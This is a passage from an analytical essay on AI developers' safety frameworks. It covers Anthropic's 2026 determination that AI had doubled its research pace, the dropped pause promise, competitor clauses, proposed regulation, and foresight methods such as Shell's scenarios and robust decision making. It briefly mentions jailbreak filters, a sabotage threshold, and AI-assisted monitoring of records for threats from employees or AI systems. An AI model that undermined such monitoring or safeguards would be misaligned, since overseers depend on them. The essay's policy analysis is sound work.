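Critics can make a strong case that it did. Anthropic revised the wording twice in the months before the decision. The final determination rests on forecasts that outsiders cannot examine, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The determination may also have come late. If the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, as METR considers plausible, nearly four months passed before Anthropic made its determination. At twice the old pace, AI would have made about eight months' worth of progress in that time.

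The delay would be serious for a threshold meant to give people time to prepare. But most researchers who examined the July evidence thought the threshold had probably not yet been crossed, and the forecast may have brought the determination forward.

The argument for the threshold is that it made Anthropic measure how much AI was speeding up its research, which it might otherwise have left vague. To decide whether progress had doubled, the company had to choose a measure and a baseline, and separate the effect of AI from that of new staff or more computing power. Its evidence also improved between reports. In February METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on a weak survey and recommended indicators that would show acceleration earlier. By August Anthropic was using such indicators, and the results were precise enough for METR to challenge the company's description of them.

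The public also learned something that surprised well-informed people. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports when Anthropic introduced them, but changed his mind after the August report disclosed a good deal of unflattering information that he thought the company could have withheld.

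The threshold is only partly responsible for this. Anthropic has to publish regular risk reports whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, and it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR's estimate would have been just as informative if the policy had set the threshold at 1.5 or 3, or had not set one. But a company is more likely to collect difficult evidence, and outsiders are more likely to read it closely, when a formal decision depends on the answer.

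That same decision encouraged the least helpful sentence in the August report. The policy's test was whether progress had doubled, so Anthropic could answer "not yet" without saying how close it was. A policy could keep the threshold and still require the company to publish its best estimate and range every time it applies the test. Readers in August would then have seen a figure just below 2 and a warning that the true figure might be higher, about three months before they learned this from METR.

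## What crossing a threshold obliges anyone to do

According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold and was still "evaluating the implications". Those implications depend on what the threshold requires of the developer, which may be to build a safeguard, publish an analysis of the risk, or delay training or release. An analysis takes staff time, a safeguard can occupy many departments for months, and a company that delays can lose customers and its lead over competitors.

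Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies mainly on safeguards and analysis. At the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to maintain its existing filters and security controls. At the threshold for novel weapons, it will extend those protections to more uses and write recommendations for policymakers. The sabotage threshold requires only an analysis of its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them and how large the risk is. The company's own plan doesn't require a delay at any threshold. The only requirement to delay is in an appendix, and it depends on what competitors do.

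### A threshold that got work done

The protections Anthropic activated in May 2025 are the best evidence that a threshold can make a company build something. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to "jailbreak" (trick into giving forbidden help) without something very like its policy. He says researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy created pressure to have them.

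Besides inventing the filters, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into its products and keep the running costs down. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and checked that partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a goal that the leadership had already endorsed in public, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to keep the work moving.

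Some of the pressure lasted after the launch. Anthropic had published a report explaining why its protections met the required standard. When staff later considered weakening a filter or granting an exemption, a colleague would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This kind of pressure takes little effort and doesn't depend on the threat of a pause.

Karnofsky had helped promote such policies, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without one. The coordination also had gaps, since the filters missed contractors' conversations for eleven months. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether protection against this one danger deserved so much of the company's effort.

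Karnofsky is less positive about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff, but much of their work went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model's enormous files. He considers this a reasonable choice, but worries that Anthropic neglected more routine improvements that would have protected it against many more threats.

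Employees also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed it had to stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing a model. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the protections, Anthropic changed the policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is plausible for amateur weapon-makers. The change also means that outsiders have to watch for revisions to the required safeguard as well as the threshold.

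### Why more distant levels achieved less

The old policy also had higher levels, which staff understood to require protection against hackers working for governments. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for these levels. According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared. Staff could try long-shot projects that would probably waste money, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon.

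He concludes that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as he runs a five-kilometre race faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. Anthropic had not set the higher levels with this in mind. It had asked in the abstract what would keep the risk low, and for very capable models that required something it didn't think it could build in time.

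The explanation fits what happened, but there are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Filters inconvenience some customers, whereas security against a government could slow down every engineer in the company. If a company chooses its goals by what is achievable, it could also meet all of them while the danger grows faster than its protections. Anthropic tries to address this by separately listing what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

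Anthropic now publishes its achievable goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one of the first, which was to develop a method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the hundreds of outsiders to whom the company offers rewards. In February 2026, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 1, 2027. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of reward programmes run between April and September, and declared the goal met on October 6. No threshold had forced Anthropic to act, though it chose the goal and judged the result itself. It had met another goal by April, but only by launching some ambitious security projects, which is far easier than completing them.

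### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Before 2026, the strongest consequence under Anthropic's policy was a delay. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would apparently have to hold off on training or deployment.

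The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace across successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version made the exception much broader, so that Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

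METR had recommended an exit clause in its original 2023 proposal, so that cautious companies would not slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. A company that used the clause was supposed to announce that its work was no longer safe. Many people still believed that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise, mainly because of competition. The overall danger depends on every leading developer. If only the careful ones stop, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

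Karnofsky also expected that a pause based on ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf and help Anthropic's competitors. He had once imagined a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for a company to make a convincing case for worldwide action. He now thinks this was a mistake, because those two points may be far apart.

The argument about competition is convenient for Anthropic, which makes money by staying at the frontier, but that doesn't make it wrong. A more serious objection is that Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the old exit if a reckless competitor caught up. Karnofsky replies that this would have taught other companies to abandon their promises at the first inconvenience. Until then, the company would also have had two incompatible plans, one based on what staff could achieve and the other on what safety would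 require.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic replaced the promise with public goals in its roadmap, regular risk reports, and commitments that depend on competitors. The company doesn't treat the roadmap goals as hard commitments and can change them, but it says it will try not to weaken them simply because it has missed them.

The risk reports must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the company concludes that AI is creating a high risk across the industry, and continues partly because its competitors are just as dangerous, it must also compare its protections with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Under the old policy, an unacceptable risk was supposed to stop the work. Now Anthropic can continue if it explains its reasons and, in this case, gets approval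 from its board and trustees.

Competitors' behaviour can also change what OpenAI and Google DeepMind do.

| Policy | What competitors are doing | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | One passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | May lower its own protections |
| Anthropic, now | None will soon have a comparable "highly capable" model | Must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
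| Anthropic, now | All those with such models can strongly argue that the risk is contained | Must match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, now | One adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI | One releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards | May relax its safeguards if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, but must announce this and stay more protective than the competitor |
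| Google DeepMind | Public models have the same ability with weaker protections | May take this into account when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind start with strong safeguards and may weaken them if a competitor is careless. Anthropic used to do the same, but as Williams and Freund point out, it now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or far behind.

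OpenAI's clause is stricter than Google DeepMind's, but the least careful developer could still lead others to weaken their protections. Suppose a careless company's protections rate 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8. OpenAI could lower its own to 3 if it judged that the overall risk would barely change, and Google DeepMind could then cite two weakly protected models.

Anthropic's clauses avoid that problem but may rarely apply. To know that every relevant competitor can contain the risk, Anthropic would need strong evidence about their secret models and security. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could continue while waiting for proof about the others. Karnofsky, who helped write these commitments, regards them mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

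### The case against the change

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He sees little in it that would bind Anthropic to do anything except what it already believes is right. That may be tolerable for a company that takes the danger seriously, but it gives little protection if the company's leaders change or make a mistake.

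Williams and Freund give the most balanced assessment, in a post expressing their own views on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a dangerous model, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought far more criticism than publishing an unfavourable report. A pause could also have been a credible warning. They think other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports.

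They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases especially capable models. Neither measure would have required a long pause, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out. And if only regulation can solve the problem, they argue, the company should have campaigned harder for it.

Their first reaction was negative, but they came to see the change more favourably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also value the risk reports, partly because these cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change weakened only its promises about future ones. They conclude that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic uses the new policy and how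 other companies respond.

Events since then have partly supported the favourable view. Anthropic has met several of its goals, and it disclosed embarrassing failures in its August risk report. But it has not yet had to decide whether to continue after concluding that a model is very dangerous, which is the situation that worried the policy's critics.

### What the November determination triggered

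The automated research threshold was Anthropic's most demanding remaining threshold. In its plan for this stage, the company promises to do ambitious security research and to check its models systematically for dangerous behaviour. It also promises to keep records of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for threats from employees or AI systems. It will publish reports on its progress and submit them to outside review.

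Much of this work began before the determination. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its jailbreak-finding system had met the standard in October. Anthropic's next regular risk report is due by February 2027 regardless of the determination. In it, the company must discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, which are strict at this threshold. For example, they say a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

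The determination may also have left some duties unchanged. For example, outside review of heavily redacted risk reports is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. The November determination did not concern any current model, so Anthropic could say that it has met the threshold but does not yet have a highly capable model. The forecasting company FutureSearch faced the same ambiguity when predicting whether Anthropic would formally declare that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds. It decided that the November statement was strong evidence that Anthropic would do so, but was not itself such a declaration.

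The duty to delay is also unlikely to apply. Anthropic may satisfy the first part of the clear-lead clause, which covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop". But the clause also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes such evidence hard to find.

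### The delays Amodei announced

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had nonetheless postponed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, for its next generation of models. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time. He says that no incident prompted the decision.

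Anthropic's policy didn't require the delay, but since April it had explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The determination and the delay came in the same month, so the same evidence may have influenced both. But the company could have made the determination and started training on schedule without breaking its policy.

A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's October share-offering document as saying that it would not slow down on its own. In the document, Anthropic described using AI to improve AI as central to its business and warned that it would lose to its competitors without doing so.

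Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits, so it starts with better methods. The estimate comes from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It also leaves out the better protection against theft that Anthropic hopes to gain. Outsiders cannot easily check how much the company gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would have switched its computers to later stages of training at that point anyway.

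Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants a law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay it by about two months.

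Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The criticism is fair if the only purpose is to slow AI development. But the wait also gives people two weeks to examine each new model before it helps build the next, and it lets Anthropic test whether such a rule is workable.

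A waiting period has another advantage over the automated research threshold. Nobody has to decide whether progress has doubled, because every significantly better model has to wait. People could still dispute what counts as significantly better, but only a few weeks would be at stake, not the company's future, so there would be less pressure to find a convenient answer.

Other people can't rely on a voluntary delay when they make plans. A government deciding how quickly to prepare for more capable AI doesn't know whether Anthropic will delay the model after this one, or whether its competitors will delay at all.

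### What state laws enforce

State laws turn some of these promises into legal duties, mainly duties to publish. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report quarterly on catastrophic risk, according to Williams and Freund. Neither California's law nor New York's specifies a capability at which a developer must hold back a model.

Anthropic complies with California's law through its Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the company ignored its plan for automated research, California would probably have to find a matching promise in the compliance framework before it could act. Even then, the fines would be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

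This arrangement has some merit. If the law covered everything a company published, the company might publish only what it was certain to achieve and drop goals like the one for finding jailbreaks. But the arrangement also gives the least legal force to the most demanding thresholds, which concern the most advanced models.

### Letting the government block a model

Amodei's proposed law would go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and submit their models to testing by the government or licensed organisations. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

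Someone would still have to decide what counts as unacceptable. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft for Congress that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds describe possible harm rather than what a model can do in a test, so officials would have to estimate the danger from the same ambiguous evidence that companies use now.

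In an earlier proposal, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) said a law should cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The company suggested that lawmakers might later add a capability threshold, because dangerous models could become cheaper to train.

Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which a regulator could do without first proving that a particular model is dangerous.

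*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
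| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability when models take unintended actions that affect third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

When the evidence is unclear, a developer can currently release a model unless someone stops it, but the MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three described as letting the government directly slow the growth of AI capabilities, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in October, that is enough time for about three years of ordinary progress.

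Liability could also make companies careful without any threshold. Amodei argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A court can decide such a case without asking whether a model had crossed a threshold. But Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough on its own, and a company cannot compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

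The US government has already restricted models without any of these laws, as Lawfare (2026) describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

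No published capability threshold triggered these restrictions, yet they had a more immediate effect than any company's safety framework has had. The government could act without waiting for a company to admit that its model was dangerous, and Anthropic could not rewrite the rule first. But other developers could not tell which capabilities would trigger the same response, so they could not prepare safeguards. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, after 19 days, and the public had no standard for judging whether they had become safe enough or should have been withdrawn at all. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

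## How scenario-based preparedness works

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which the company could not have predicted from any published threshold. A company can still prepare for such an order by planning its response, asking for example which customers would move to older models and what evidence might allow the newer ones to return. Strategic foresight offers several methods for working through such questions systematically.

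### Scanning for changes that could matter

Scanning is a search for things that could happen, including unlikely ones, and for early signs of them. People thinking about the future tend to drift into predicting it instead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how RAND ran a scan for the US Army, which was planning up to 30 years ahead.

Sixteen experts imagined knowing nothing about the next 30 years. Before answering a question about the Army's plans, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world at the end of that period. The organisers sent everyone the full list of questions and let each person write ten new ones. Fourteen people finished a third round, in which they ranked their questions and explained how each one mattered to how the Army operates.

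The experts asked whether the United States was still the world's policeman and whether another country could threaten it militarily, but none asked whether the seas still contained water. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, without anyone having to forecast them. But panel members can only ask about things they know of, and everyone on this panel worked at RAND. Almost half were serving officers.

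A similar panel on AI might ask whether anyone can download a model as good as the best commercial one, or whether companies have stopped releasing their best models at all.

### Building contrasting futures at Shell

In the 1970s, Pierre Wack ran the part of Shell's planning department that studied the business environment. The oil company had adopted a system in 1965 that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would be more of the same. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) explains that forecasts of this kind are dangerous because they are usually right but fail when the world changes, which is when a company most needs them.

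Wack's first scenarios, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep or loosen the rules that favoured its national oil companies. The four futures gave managers little help, because they already knew about both uncertainties and each future pointed to a different strategy. AI scenarios built only from "fast or slow" and "open or closed" could easily have the same weakness.

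The planners made more progress once they separated what was uncertain from what was predetermined. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares five or six days later. Similarly, data centres already under construction will almost certainly add computing power for AI over the next few years, although nobody knows what developers will achieve with it.

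For oil, Wack's team studied what each producing country wanted. Some had huge reserves but could not usefully spend much more income, while others needed the income but lacked the reserves. No country had both the reserves and the need, so none had a good reason to pump as much oil as the demand forecasts required. A sharp rise in prices was therefore close to certain, though its timing was uncertain.

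In September 1972 Shell's planners gave the company's top managers two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether the world responded through markets, through government intervention or hardly at all. The second family showed what would have to be true for business to continue as usual. One of its scenarios required three "miracles". Explorers had to find enough oil in every region, the producing countries had to pump it whether or not they needed the money, and no war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity.

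Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province about a 30 percent chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If the provinces were independent, the chance of success in just three of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 percent. Managers who expected business as usual could now see that they were relying on several unlikely finds. The same exercise would be useful to anyone who thinks AI needs no special preparation, because they would have to list everything that must go right.

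Shell then asked its main operating companies to test their current strategies against two of the disruption scenarios, with a more hopeful scenario as a check. No more than a third of its important decision centres acted on what they learned. Wack concluded that well-made scenarios were not enough, and that planners had to start from the concerns of the managers who would use them.

For the 1973 set, which preceded that October's oil embargo, the planners also added two "phantom" scenarios that they believed were illusions. The disruption came five years late in one, the typical time to bring an oil facility into service, and 15 years late in the other, the typical time to pay one off. The planners used these scenarios to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that failed to arrive.

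### Finding the assumptions under a plan

Wack's team started from the outside world, whereas assumption-based planning, which RAND developed from its Army work, starts from an existing plan. Planners first list the assumptions the plan depends on. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption "load-bearing" if its failure would force a big change in the plan. Planners then ask which load-bearing assumptions could plausibly fail within the planning period, and what would make them fail.

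The remaining steps produce signposts and two kinds of action. Shaping actions make an assumption more or less likely to hold, while hedging actions prepare the organisation in case it fails. For example, someone organising a picnic can hedge against rain by clearing a space indoors, but no shaping action is possible because they can't change the weather.

Shell again provides a more serious example, which Dewar and colleagues take from a book by the strategist Peter Schwartz. The company was considering a platform costing several billion dollars to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment relied on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of the market. Shell's planners imagined that a reforming Soviet Union might bring about the end of this limit, and identified people who could lead the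 reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as his chief adviser in 1985. Shell hedged by trying harder to cut the cost of the platform. In a separate plan for a fall in oil prices, it took a shaping action by starting research on a cleaner gasoline that it could sell for more.

The public health agency described earlier could use the same steps. Its plan might assume that people will only be able to use the AI models most helpful to a weapon-maker through their developers' filters. That assumption would fail if someone stole such a model or if a downloadable one caught up. A good signpost would be a downloadable model that matches the scores commercial models had when their developers first turned on stricter filters. As a shaping action, the agency could fund research on safeguards that are hard to remove from a downloaded model.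 As a hedge, it could expand outbreak detection.

A signpost should be clear and hard to fake, but many are neither. The Army's planners wanted a sign that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. They decided that even seven UN interventions in a row would not prove it, and that someone would have to weigh the instances for and against. Scenario planners therefore face the same kind of ambiguous evidence that Anthropic found in biology, but the ambiguity does less harm because they only have to look more closely when a signpost is in doubt.

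Planners can't take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues use two questions to decide which ones to start now. They first ask whether there will be any warning before the assumption fails. If so, they ask whether the warning will come early enough to complete the action. If not, they ask whether the organisation could complete the action quickly after the failure. An action can wait only if the answer to this second question is yes.

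Suppose the health agency expects six months' warning of a dangerous downloadable model. It can wait to write new advice for hospitals, which takes two months, but it should start now on a laboratory network that takes three years. But the test depends on estimating the warning correctly. If AI progress doubles in speed, the six months become three.

Assumptions can also fail together. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, different combinations. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering each failure on its own, with rare exceptions, because a planning staff could never work through every combination. That is sensible advice for a planning group, but planners who follow it could miss a future in which thieves steal a model in the same year that a government cuts its funding for outbreak detection.

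### Choosing by regret

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a method called robust decision making, in which analysts use computers to examine hundreds to millions of scenarios, each pairing a possible future with a strategy. The method is for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely various outcomes are or how to value them. All three are true of advanced AI. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) stresses that the computing is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

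The analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in as many futures as possible. One way to measure this is regret, which is how much more a strategy costs in a given future than the best strategy for that future would have. The table shows a small example with illustrative numbers. Each cell shows the total cost, which is spending on safeguards plus the damage that still occurs, with the regret in brackets.

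| Investment | Slow progress | Uneven progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring only | 5 + 5 = 10 (0) | 5 + 55 = 60 (20) | 5 + 195 = 200 (110) | 110 |
| Broad defences, such as outbreak detection and faster software repair | 30 + 0 = 30 (20) | 30 + 10 = 40 (0) | 30 + 90 = 120 (30) | 30 |
| Crash programme to secure the strongest models | 80 + 0 = 80 (70) | 80 + 5 = 85 (45) | 80 + 10 = 90 (0) | 70 |

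If progress is slow, testing alone is cheapest at 10. Broad defences would cost 30, so choosing them would mean a regret of 20. If progress is fast, the crash programme is cheapest at 90, and broad defences cost 30 more. Across the three futures, the largest regret is 30 for broad defences, 110 for testing alone and 70 for the crash programme. A planner who wants the smallest worst-case regret would therefore choose broad defences, although they are the best option in only one future.

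The result depends on the numbers. If broad defences left more than 130 units of damage in the fast future instead of 90, the crash programme would have the smallest worst-case regret.

The rule also ignores probability. If slow progress had a 90 percent chance and the other futures 5 percent each, testing alone would cost 22 on average, broad defences 35 and the crash programme about 81. A planner who trusted those probabilities would choose testing alone. Lempert and colleagues prefer to introduce probabilities late in the analysis and ask what they would have to be to change the decision. If only slow and fast progress were possible, broad defences would have the lowest average cost whenever the chance of fast progress was between 20 and 62.5 percent. Two planners who put that chance at 25 and 60 percent could therefore disagree about AI timelines and still both choose broad defences.

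The smallest-regret rule comes from the statistician L. J. Savage, and Lempert and colleagues use it as a starting point rather than a formula. They warn that it can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster, and that people can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take each future. In their method, analysts search by computer for futures in which a promising strategy fails, show these to the people involved, devise a better strategy and repeat the search. When Lempert and colleagues applied this to global sustainable development, they found no fixed near-term strategy that was robust, so they turned to strategies that change in response to events.

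To add such a strategy to the illustrative table, suppose the agency buys broad defences now and starts the crash programme if signposts point to fast progress. If this costs 35, 45 and 100 in the three futures, the largest regret is 25, lower than for any of the original options. But if the warning comes late and the cost in the fast future rises to 130, the largest regret becomes 40, and broad defences alone would be the safer choice.

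The method can fail if analysts leave out the future that occurs. Lempert and colleagues recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, while another expected a three-hour working day. Nobody could tell at the time which prediction would be right, so a planner would have done best to keep both. For the same reason, analysts should include doubtful futures at first and remove them later if they prove impossible.

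Robustness also doesn't suit everyone's aims. Lempert and colleagues give the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for a small chance of great wealth, and who therefore care most about the few futures in which they could win. An AI company that would rather fail than come second might reason the same way and choose differently from a health agency looking at the same table.

### London's flood plan

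An adaptive pathway is a plan made up of a series of choices, with dates or conditions for moving from one to the next. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, applies the idea to London's defences against tidal floods. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan is based on a sea level rise of 90 centimetres in the estuary by 2100, but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres.

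The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood defences and the number of people and buildings that depend on them. It reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains.

The largest choice concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against storm tides. A fact sheet, *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), describes four options for the end of the century. Engineers could improve the existing barrier, combine it with areas that store floodwater, build a new barrier, or build one with locks. A barrier with locks could close for ordinary high tides as well as storms, because boats could still pass. The defences upstream would then not have to be raised.

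The engineers don't need to choose yet, but they have to choose early enough to finish building in time. If London needs a new barrier by 2070 and planning and construction take 30 years, they must decide by 2040. If the sea rises faster and London needs the barrier ten years sooner, they must decide by 2030.

Something like this happened after the Environment Agency completed a ten-year review in 2021. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* reports that sea level rise had accelerated and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. In 2023 the agency updated the plan. It brought the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050, and moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040. All the options stay open until that decision, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.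 The agency has since added a 15-year review, which its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) lists among the updates for August 2026.

Both changes brought difficult work forward, so they would be hard to mistake for attempts to avoid it. The planners also have advantages that people preparing for AI lack. They can measure sea level in an agreed unit, and it changes little between reviews.

### What a trigger does in these plans

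Most of these methods include triggers, some of which are thresholds. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an "event or threshold" that shows whether an assumption is becoming more vulnerable. **When planners reach a signpost, they review the plan or switch to another they have already prepared, and they can revise the signpost as they learn more.** Under a safety framework, by contrast, a developer has promised in advance what it will do if it crosses a capability threshold, so revising the threshold can look like avoiding that promise. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to signposts because the company can move them.

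In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its pace of progress had doubled. By one indicator, it was 1.97 times the earlier pace. A planner could have set a signpost at "clearly faster than before" and started a review well before August, without having to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to 2. However, the review might not have led to any action.

### Scenarios written for AI

Scenario writers have applied these methods to AI, but the subject changes while they work. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, developed a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Starting with the same first step as Shell's current planners, its team listed 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 33 million combinations, so any set short enough to read must leave out nearly all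 of them. The team also had to keep revising the scenarios during those months as AI developed.

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is unlike Shell's. It tells one detailed story of how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027, with one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. The more hopeful ending starts from roughly the same premises as the other, so the two are useful for comparing responses to fast progress but can't show how a plan would perform if progress were slow.

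The authors' precision did allow them to check their work, and they have updated their forecasts several times since.

| Date | What the authors found or forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, though their median dates were later |
| February 2026 | Measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
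| July 2026 | A preliminary update raised 65 percent to about 75 percent |
| August 2026 | Forecasts only slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | A "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 |

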